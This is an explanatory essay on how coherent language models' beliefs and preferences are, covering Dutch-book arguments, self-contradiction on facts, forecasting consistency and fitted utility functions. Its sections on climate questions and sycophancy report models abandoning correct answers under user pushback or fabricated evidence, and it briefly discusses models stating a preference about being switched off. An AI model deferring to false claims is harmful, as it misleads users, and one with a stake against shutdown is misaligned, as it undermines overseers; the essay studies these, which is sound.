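If two of five historians think the bridge opened in 1932, two think 1937, and one thinks 1940, a vote on each question will reject 1932 by three to two, reject 1937 by three to two, and accept "1932 or 1937" by four to one. The majority's answers contradict each other even though each historian is consistent. Greedy selection in effect holds a separate vote on every question, with the model's probabilities as the votes.

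Philosophers disagree about whether answering like this is a fault. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Since whatever is known is true, nobody could properly give all three answers. Defenders of "weak" assertion, such as Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst, think a speaker may give the most likely answer, which can produce this conflict. Goldstein doesn't take sides, because he thinks the problem is much harder to excuse when the answers are bets or choices.

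### Bets and choices

Suppose next that we ask the model how likely A and B are, and that it divides its probability among three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. A greedy model answers 30% for A, because P1 is the most likely hypothesis and the other two assign different probabilities to A. It answers 40% for B for the same reason. But P2 and P3 assign the same probability to "A or B", and together they outweigh P1 by 0.6 to 0.4, so the model answers 30%. An answer of 70% would have matched its other two.

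A person with the same uncertainty would do something else. She would average the three hypotheses, weighting each by its probability:

$$0.4 \times 30\% + 0.3 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 21\%$$

The same sum gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which fit together.

Goldstein uses an imaginary casino to turn the model's answers into a Dutch book. He asks the model for the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays $100 if a given claim is true. The probabilities in the table give prices of $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B". The casino sells the model the first two bets for $70 and buys the third from it for $30, so the model is $40 down. If A or B is true, the model collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither is true, no bet pays out, so the model loses $40 in either case.

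Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Here the model spreads its probability over four ways of ranking three options:

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

(The paper gives the first total as 0.8 in one sentence, but the rankings it lists add up to 0.6.) A greedy model asked to choose between two options at a time picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so a trader can charge it a penny for each swap. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, except that all the voters are inside one system. The same paradox produced the cycle in Bales's example of the company board.

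Goldstein adds that sampling makes the problem worse because two rankings are then enough for a cycle. This is slightly overstated. If the two rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, then C always comes last and no cycle of three can arise, although a trader could still profit by asking about A and B repeatedly until the model reversed its answer. With the four rankings in the table, one round of three sampled answers forms a cycle 28% of the time, while greedy selection always produces one.

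### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends on two assumptions about a model's probabilities. One, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the probabilities fit what the sentences mean. A semantically coherent model is as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as "no" to "Is A not true?". It also can't assign a probability of 0.8 to A, 0.8 to B and 1 to "A and B".

Real models fall short of this. Goldstein cites work by Lukas Berglund and colleagues on models that had learned who Valentina Tereshkova was from a sentence beginning with her name and saying she was the first woman in space. When asked who the first woman in space was, they couldn't answer. GPT-4 had the problem much less than GPT-3. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test for a similar property, extensionality, which a model has if its probabilities depend on events and not on how they are described.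 A model without it can lose money for simpler reasons than Goldstein's. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts Dutch books against any model that gives different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences, and reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise such equivalences.

In principle, a model could also depart from meaning in a way that makes its answers consistent. In Goldstein's sketch, the model would answer A and B first. Since "no" is its most likely answer to both, it would then raise the probability of "no" for "A or B" from 0.2 to 1. He leaves open whether anyone could do this for a whole language. It would also make the model worse at predicting text. People who accept A usually accept "A or B" as well, so many people in the training text must accept "A or B", but the model would give that answer a probability of 0.

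The other assumption is that the model is so uncertain that no hypothesis has a probability above one half. If one did, it would decide every vote, and the answers would be consistent because they all came from it. Uncertainty alone doesn't produce a conflict, though. In the casino example, P2 and P3 also had to give different answers about A and about B but the same answer about "A or B". Something similar is true of preferences. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences among three prices can't form a cycle if every ranking puts one price first and the others lower the further they are from it.

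The limit on confidence in three inconsistent beliefs also applies to these answers. If three answers conflict and the probabilities respect meaning, at least one answer has a probability of two-thirds or less. So if a model repeats each of three conflicting answers nine times out of ten, its probabilities don't respect meaning, and the conflict has a different cause from the one Goldstein describes.

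Forecasts by recent models look more like that. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a share's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning per dollar staked. This ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. So the models were incoherent, as Goldstein would predict. But when asked each question five times, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer every time for 95% of them. An answer with a probability of two-thirds would have only about a 13% chance of coming up five times in a row, so most of this model's answers were far more stable than those in Goldstein's examples.

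If the model had been drawing at random on several coherent hypotheses, its average answers should have been close to coherent, like those of the person who said 21%, 25% and 46%. But averaging five attempts helped only modestly. Adding a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made the forecasts less coherent. The incoherence seems to come mostly from answers that depend on wording as well as meaning, which is a different fault from the one that is supposed to be unavoidable.

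Goldstein's reasons for expecting uncertainty also come from one stage of training. Human text is varied, so a model trained to predict it does best by spreading its probability over many continuations, and he adds that developers penalise extreme predictions. Reinforcement learning instead moves probability towards whichever answer scores best, even if few people would have written it. Goldstein mentions further training in a footnote and treats it as irrelevant. The model's words still come from probabilities after further training, but the training can change how those probabilities are spread.

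Written reasoning weakens the argument further. A model that reasons before it answers can list several estimates, average them and arrive at 21%, after which it is unlikely to give any other answer. Nothing ensures that it will use the same estimates in the next conversation, so its answers may still be inconsistent, but they no longer have to be. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a survey of the evidence, reports that extra reasoning brought models much closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in one set of tests. In another study, reinforcement for accurate forecasts reduced the models' incoherence, although the developers weren't aiming for consistency. Substantial violations remained even in models that reasoned at length. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Goldstein's: nothing in the way a language model produces words guarantees that its separate answers will be consistent.

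### One agent per conversation

Goldstein's barrier disappears when the model's earlier answers are in its context. If those answers put A at 30% and B at 40%, a model that has learned the probability axioms has only one sensible continuation for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be coherent across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists for only one conversation.

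The four rankings show how an agent of the context could be coherent, and what kind of agent it would be. Suppose we ask about A and B first, and the model picks A. Only two of the rankings fit that answer, and they favour B over C by two to one, so the model picks B next. That leaves only the ranking A, B, C, so the model picks A over C with certainty, and its choices don't form a cycle.

But suppose we start with C and A. The model picks C, which leaves three equally likely rankings. Two of them put B above A, so it picks B over A. Whichever it picks between B and C, A is last. So the same model ranks A first or last depending on the order of the three questions.

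Asking the questions together seems to make a great difference in practice too. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero. For a similar reason, Andrews recommends testing a model's coherence within a single role, such as weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser, who has picked A over B and B over C and sticks to A over C despite preferring C. Gustafsson objected that such a person acts against a preference she still has. This objection probably doesn't apply here, because once the first two answers are in the context, the model gives "C" no probability and so shows no sign of still preferring it. The model looks more like someone who makes up her mind as the questions arrive. Her preferences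 may be orderly by the end, but we couldn't use them to predict what she would have said if we had started with a different question.

### Coherent states inside the network

Another reply to the argument, which Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose in *Are language models rational?*, is to read a model's credence, or degree of belief, directly from its token probabilities. Roughly, they divide the total probability of all the affirmative answers to a question by the total for affirmative and negative answers together. In the bridge example, this gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which are coherent credences even though the model's answers are inconsistent. Other researchers train a separate program to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and its predictions sometimes differ from the model's answers.

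Goldstein replies that these states don't do what beliefs do. A person's belief that it is raining leads her to take an umbrella only because she also wants to stay dry. A language model has nothing that works like that desire. It picks words because they are probable, and probability doesn't behave like value. If A and B can't both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but the value of getting A or B is an average of their values. For example, the prospect of getting one of two $10 prizes is worth $10, not $20.

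He admits that a network could in theory contain both credences and desires and use them to set its token probabilities. To show that this wouldn't be enough, he imagines a person trapped inside a language model who controls only its token probabilities. He says her bets in the casino would still lose money, and the best she could do is hide a message in them, perhaps by making their first letters spell "help".

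But if she really controls the token probabilities, she can make $21 the most likely answer for A, $25 for B and $46 for "A or B", and greedy selection will then give coherent prices. She fails only if something else forces her to keep the probabilities spread out in a way that makes the prices incoherent. So the example doesn't independently support the argument, because it relies on the same assumption about uncertainty, which training may remove.

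Goldstein's other requirement, that a belief must guide behaviour, is more persuasive. Friedman and Duede (2026) also argue, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that looking for beliefs inside the network is too fragile unless researchers tie what they find to what the system does.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt about whether a model's states are beliefs. They distinguish irrational systems, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, which break norms that apply to them, from arational ones, such as a toaster, to which the norms don't apply. In their view, a state is a belief if being false makes it defective. The states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict the text badly, and falsehoods can be good predictors of what people write. Training that rewards truthful answers can turn some of these states into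 beliefs. If they are right, chat assistants are better candidates for irrationality than the pure text predictors Goldstein describes.

### How much coherence beliefs require

Goldstein thinks incoherence could also keep language models from having beliefs and desires at all. Many philosophers are interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that this view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and doesn't require consciousness. But it does require the system's behaviour to make some sort of sense.

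Philosophers in this tradition disagree about how rational a system must be. Davidson's principle of charity requires speakers to be largely rational. Daniel Dennett requires that we can reliably predict a system by treating it as a rational agent. The strictest version of the view requires a system to obey every axiom of decision theory, so a single cycle of preferences would disqualify it. Goldstein considers this too strong, since it would probably disqualify humans. He is more tempted by David Lewis's idea that your credences and desires are the most natural ones that approximately fit your choices, in which case local failures would not disqualify a system.

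Eric Schwitzgebel asks instead whether someone fits the ordinary stereotype of a believer. A driver who believes a bridge is closed will say so if asked, take another route, and be surprised to see cars crossing it. She can lack some of these dispositions and still largely fit the stereotype. None of these philosophers gives a figure for how much coherence is enough. Goldstein suggests being coherent as often as humans are might be enough, and researchers could measure that.

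Goldstein also argues that models fail in the wrong way, not just too often. If an organism takes the best available option 95% of the time and chooses at random the other 5%, the best explanation of its behaviour is that it more or less pursues what it values. Humans are harder to describe, but psychologists can explain many of their lapses as specific biases that interfere with an underlying tendency to choose well. Goldstein says a language model fits neither description. We already know that it simply follows its token probabilities, so we don't need to suppose that it is aiming at something and missing.

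This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Every language model follows its token probabilities, so that fact alone doesn't tell us what a model will do. We also need to know why some tokens are more probable than others. When an assistant is repairing a program, the best explanation may be that the more probable tokens are the ones that would repair it. If the assistant also tends to pick the first option on any list, that is the sort of specific bias that Goldstein allows in humans.

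A noisy agent can even have exactly the kind of output probabilities that a language model has. Goldstein mentions one such agent in a footnote and leaves it for further research. It chooses better options more often, in proportion to an exponential of their value, so that between two options

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

where u is its utility function. If A and B are equally good, it picks each half the time, and the better A is, the closer the probability of picking A gets to 1. It picks A more than half the time exactly when A has the higher utility. Since utilities are numbers and can't go round in a circle, its majority choices can't either.

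The four rankings that Goldstein uses therefore can't come from such an agent, because their majorities form a cycle. Psychologists distinguish weak stochastic transitivity, which forbids cycles among majority choices, from a mixture model, in which a chooser draws at random from several transitive rankings (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*). Neither implies the other. Goldstein's example fits the mixture model but violates weak stochastic transitivity.

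An agent that pursues one set of values with some noise differs from a system that mixes many sets. But both can choose by sampling from probabilities, so we have to test a given model to find out which it resembles. Song and colleagues examined 60,000 choices between gambles by ten of Meta's older Llama models. They found substantial evidence against either pattern only 11 times, always in versions further trained for chat. This casts doubt on the claim that predicting text by itself makes cycles inevitable, although the models had to answer with a single token and the gambles covered a narrow range.

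Goldstein has since taken a more open view. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein call the instability of models' outputs potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but offer two replies. One is that each session has its own agent, so the agent in a conversation about chess wants to win, while the agent in a conversation about poetry doesn't. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the outputs. In that case, changing answers would be a sign of lying rather than a lack of beliefs.

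They also find it natural to describe coding agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, in terms of beliefs and intentions. But they note that the user supplies such an agent's goals, that its memory usually ends with the session, and that its behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences. They conclude that the question is open.

The two users who asked about being switched off can't settle it either. If a model says "I don't mind" 60% of the time and "I'd rather continue" 40% of the time, it could be expressing one weak preference noisily or mixing two firm, opposite ones. Any split between two options fits both explanations. A researcher would need to add at least a third option, such as being paused for a week, and ask about each pair many times to see whether the majority answers form a cycle.

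## How often language models contradict themselves on matters of fact

Matters of fact are easier to test than attitudes to being switched off, because factual questions have right answers. If a model gives two conflicting answers, an experimenter can see which one is wrong and look for the cause, which might be missing knowledge, random variation from sampling, deference to the user or a faulty inference. Missing knowledge and random variation often go together, since a model that hasn't learned an answer tends to spread its probability over several.

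### The same question ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals. A typical one might be that emotional advertising makes people more likely to buy. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They did this with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in 2025.

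GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses. It was right every time for 72.9% and wrong every time for 13.9%. Its answers varied for the other 13.2%, compared with 19.8% for GPT-3.5. Some press reports treated the 72.9% as a measure of consistency, which leaves out the hypotheses the model consistently got wrong. SciTechDaily, for example, wrote that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases.

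GPT-5 mini was right about 80% of the time overall, and most of its mistakes weren't random. About 70% of its wrong answers were about hypotheses that it got wrong every time. It nearly always gave the same answer when asked about the same hypothesis again. If it had instead had an 80% chance of being right each time, whatever the hypothesis, it would have been right all ten times for only about 11% of hypotheses.

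The likely reason is that GPT-5 mini usually answered "true". When an article had found no support for a hypothesis, the model said so only 16.4% of the time. Given its overall score of 80%, the articles must have supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always printed "true" would therefore have scored at least 76% without ever contradicting itself. Cicek and colleagues lower the model's score to 60% to correct for guessing, assuming that a guesser would score 50%, but the model scored at most about four percentage points higher than the program that always prints "true".

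They conclude that ChatGPT can reproduce the language of logic but doesn't grasp cause and effect. Part of their evidence is that it did worst on hypotheses about effects that depend on another condition. But a model that usually answers "true" will do worse on any kind of hypothesis that is more often false, so this pattern doesn't show that the conditions caused the errors.

It is also unclear how good reasoning would have helped here, because nobody can work out from the wording of a hypothesis how an experiment turned out. Even a marketing professor who hadn't read the article would have to guess. When the model's answers varied, the best explanation is that it didn't know the result and sampling produced different answers on different occasions. The consistent mistakes look more like a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains.

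The study tested only a small version of ChatGPT. *Jagged competencies* reports a similar test, which repeated the same prompts on the same data for fifteen weeks. The test found that consistency differed significantly between ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's model.

### Steady and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues generally put each question to a model at least 30 times, and separate steady error from scattered error with the formulas

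$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. For a set of questions, the measure is the summed variance divided by the total error. The main version of the formula uses logarithms, but squared distances gave similar results and are easier to work through by hand.

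Suppose two models answer the same question 30 times each, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The earlier model is right 18 times, so its average score is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The later model is right 27 times.

| | Right out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
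| Earlier model | 18 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Later model | 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The later model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 because its bias fell faster than its variance. It also contradicts itself less often, with two randomly sampled answers to the same question differing 18% of the time, down from 48% for the earlier model. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean users will see more contradictions.

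When we score a single question this way, error-incoherence always equals the proportion of right answers. It can fall as a model improves only when we score many questions together, for example because the model stops making scattered mistakes on some questions but keeps making steady ones on others. By the same measure, GPT-5 mini's errors in Cicek's Washington State University study would score at most about 0.3.

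Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge questions and repairs to real software, which were scored by which automatic tests the repaired program passed. Longer reasoning was linked to scattered errors on all of these tasks, and in the software repairs, so was taking more actions.

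Question difficulty can't fully explain the link, since it also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. A gap in the model's knowledge can't easily explain it either, because the same model made both the long and the short attempts.

Longer reasoning may not cause the scatter, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. This explanation better fits the finding that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the experimenters allowed more reasoning. Some of the scatter also comes from outside the model. In the science and general knowledge tests, each attempt came with a different random set of worked examples, so the context varied as well as the sampling.

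Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer rise when they trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was scatter.

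Averaging helps with errors that vary between attempts. Combining several of o4-mini's attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but didn't change the bias. This works for a quiz, but it can't undo an action an assistant has already taken, such as deleting the wrong file.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This claim goes beyond their results, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from random variation and doesn't measure how much harm the steady error does. They also acknowledge that all their tasks had well-chosen targets, and that steady error could come to dominate if developers trained a system on a badly chosen one. The experiments do support the claim that random variation accounts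 for much of the error on hard questions, but they don't show whether a given model varies because it lacks the knowledge or because it makes a different slip each time.

### Questions that logic ties together

A model can repeat the same answer every time and still contradict what it says about a related question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions about future events from prediction markets and news articles, and had a language model write related questions to go with them. They then asked various models for the probability of each event, one question at a time, and checked the answers against ten rules. For instance:

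- The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1.
- A question and its paraphrase must get the same probability.
- If one event guarantees another, it can't be more probable than the other.
- The chance that a bill passes the lower house, times the chance that it passes the upper house if it does, must equal the chance that it passes both.

To score a violation, they work out how much a bettor could be sure of winning against the model, as in a Dutch book. If a model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its not happening, the score is

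$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

which is zero when $p + q = 1$. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, and they count anything from there upwards as a failure. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.06, although these also miss 1 by a tenth. That seems right, because the first number leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second leaves only 1%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the first rule, which involves negation, for 58% of the market questions. It also failed for 56% of the paraphrases, which require no logic. Sensitivity to wording and variation between attempts could therefore account for most of the failures, and there is little sign that the model misunderstood negation.

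The problem persists in newer models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about events that took place after its training. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed 1 by about 0.2. When they divided the possible outcomes into three or more, the total typically missed 1 by nearly 0.5. (Both figures are square roots of average squared errors, so a few large misses count heavily.)

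Averaging ten separate runs cut the squared errors by 42%. If all of the error had come from independent variation between runs, averaging should have cut the squared errors by about 90%. So random variation probably explains a little under half of the problem, and the rest comes from forecasts that reliably differ when they shouldn't.

Some of that reliable difference depends on how an experimenter obtains the probability. In a test of Qwen3.8-27B described in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model violated the rule for opposites by 0.293 when the experimenters read the probability from its first token, and by 0.122 when it stated the probability in words. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities directly, violated the rule by 0.064. It still tended to agree too readily with single statements, so its probabilities for three exclusive outcomes added up to 0.14 too much.

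Models are also much more consistent on some tests. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models had excellent scores for consistency between the outcomes of a single event. One likely reason is that a model can consider these outcomes together. Andrews and Sarkar found something similar when they put all their questions about a share into one query.

### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

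Paleka and colleagues found that the more inconsistent forecasters they tested were generally also less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between this score and total inconsistency was 0.62 for the market questions and 0.49 for the news questions. With a second measure of inconsistency, which allows for the noise in a forecaster that works by simulation, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

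The link between breaking a rule and forecasting poorly varies greatly from rule to rule. It was strongest for the rule about the two houses, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the first scoring method. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Only a few forecasters took part, and better models may simply be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for inconsistency on the first method. Paleka and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Harsh Raj and others that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on a quiz about common misconceptions.

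If inconsistency caused the poor forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to follow a consistency rule more closely. This worked for that rule, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. This isn't surprising, since a forecaster who says 50% to everything obeys the rules for opposites and paraphrases perfectly.

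In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, and the smallest fix is to make both 45%. That improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct. As Harman said of beliefs in general, logic shows that at least one must change but not which.

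Training a second model to read the reasons behind each forecast before adjusting it reduced violations by 82–90% and improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model removed every violation when it reconciled the forecasts, but it made them less accurate.

This suggests that the conflicting forecasts often rested on different pieces of evidence, each with some merit. GPT-5.1 had searched the web separately for each question and could not compare the results. Its position was a bit like David Lewis's with his two maps of Princeton. The fault was in failing to combine the information, and each forecast may have been a sensible inference from what the model had found.

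Translating a question changes its wording more than paraphrasing does, and it can also change a model's answer. UNESCO and University College London tested language models on climate science for the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* (2026). For nearly half of the questions, the same model gave different answers in different languages, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026).

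Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* gives the report's explanation that answers depend on how much good training text a model has had in each language. This is an odd kind of ignorance, because a model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili has learned the fact but can't always use it when it matters, just as someone might know a neighbour's name but be unable to recall it from her flat number.

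### Answers that change under pressure

The climate researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with mild disagreement, then claimed to be experts and offered made-up evidence. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that the models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disagreed. All 15 accepted some false claims, and a few agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

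News reports differ on how easily this happened. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* says that eight out of ten models changed their responses when users mildly disagreed or made plausible false claims. The UN's own news story, republished by allAfrica, says that about eight in ten of *the answers that changed* did so at the first disagreement. The difference is large, because if accuracy fell by about a third of all answers, the UN's figure implies that the first mild objection reversed only about a quarter of all answers.

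Changing an answer when someone objects isn't always a mistake. A user's disagreement is some evidence that the answer is wrong, and made-up evidence looks like a good reason to anyone who can't check it. But "I don't think that's right" is a very weak reason to change an answer about carbon dioxide. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* also reports that the models were no less accurate when a user only claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic. They gave way only once the user started to argue. Deference is therefore the best explanation for the early reversals, though some of those answers may have been unstable and could have changed if the user had just asked again.

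An experimenter also has to challenge wrong answers to tell whether a model is deferring to the user or usefully rechecking its work. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"*, summarises a study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues that did this with older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using questions about mathematics and medicine. The models gave in to the user in 58% of cases. Simply telling a model it was wrong produced the most changes towards the right answer, while objections that cited sources produced the highest rate of changes towards a wrong one. Being misled by a citation is more like gullibility than politeness. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test with GPT 5.4 mini and two smaller models, which uses only factual questions so that the experimenters can check each answer before and after the pressure.

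Repeating a claim without arguing for it has a less uniform effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed models a simulated news feed and then asked them to rate statements from it alongside new ones. Google's Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as truer, as people tend to. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality, not just truth. GPT-5-nano didn't rate them as any truer and was mildly sceptical of them. Since the models responded differently, being swayed by repetition can't be an unavoidable result of predicting text.

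The climate report's best evidence of faulty inference comes from a test that involved no arguing. Models were right 72–89% of the time when asked whether a single policy would increase or reduce warming. The researchers then asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. A tax on coal and a ban on new coal plants, for example, might overlap and so achieve less. Hindustan Times reports an average score of 33.8% on these questions, when guessing would give 33.3%. The right answers came from a climate simulator, so some of the failure may be ignorance of how that simulator works. But a model that answered "the same" for every pair of policies would never contradict itself, so asking it again wouldn't reveal that it hadn't worked anything out.

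## Whether language models have coherent preferences

Researchers have no list of correct answers for a model's preferences, as they do for factual questions, so they can only ask it to make many choices and check whether those choices are consistent. Several teams have done this since early 2025, and they disagree about the result, partly because small changes in the questions can greatly change the answers.

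### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed these two at a time to 23 language models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers A or B. They usually asked each question ten times with sampling on, then swapped the two options and repeated this. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of them, concentrating on pairs where the model's preference looked close.

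To allow for choices that vary, they fitted what is called a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that shifts from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

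Suppose tea has an average utility of 1.5, coffee 0.5 and cocoa −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that a language model will pick tea over coffee 84% of the time (Φ(1)), coffee over cocoa equally often, and tea over cocoa 98% of the time (Φ(2)). But the formula can't fit every set of choices. If a model picked tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa 84% of the time, but tea over cocoa only half the time, no averages and variances would fit all three results.

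The larger language models fitted better. They were more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues took three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the model's choices between them would form a cycle. That probability would be 25% for a model that tossed a coin every time and about 4% for the tea drinker just described. For the largest models, it was below 1%.

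The larger models also assigned a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, a utility closer to the average utility of its prizes, which is the value the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

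Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", that these become more coherent as the models grow, and that they go beyond opinions parroted from the training text. The 60% figure is the weakest part of their case. Picking the favourite that often would be impressive among 20 paintings but would show almost nothing between two, and even the largest models passed over their supposed favourite up to 40% of the time. The low rate of cycles is much better evidence that the choices have some order.

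### What a good fit proves

If a model always chose the option whose description came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and a utility function would fit them almost perfectly. A good fit therefore shows that a model's choices follow some ranking, but not that the ranking reflects preferences about the outcomes described.

The fitted rankings mostly look sensible. A serious rival explanation is that larger models know more about which outcomes people generally call better, and answer accordingly. This would also explain why larger models have similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training text. It explains the odder results described below less well, since few people would openly endorse them.

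They also found support inside the networks. A simple program trained on a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, and it did so more accurately for larger models. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from the A-or-B format alone. But a model that merely knew which outcomes people prefer would also need to represent that knowledge internally.

The same procedure works when a model plays a role. Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama model that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. So one network can produce different rankings, each fitting its role. The default answers may well express the preferences of the Assistant persona, but their coherence can't show that the network as a whole has those preferences.

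### A model that always picks "A"

Averaging over the two orders can hide a model's bias toward whichever option comes first. A model that answers "A" to every question chooses tea over coffee every time when tea comes first and never when tea comes second, so the average is exactly 50%. The same is true of every other pair, so the model would appear indifferent between all the options.

Always answering with the same letter, whichever order the options came in, wouldn't have produced the main findings by accident. A model that did this would be as indecisive as possible, and its cycle rate would be 25%. The difficulty is with models that do it only some of the time, such as GPT-4o, which tended to answer "A" in both orders when it had no clear favourite, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to answer "B".

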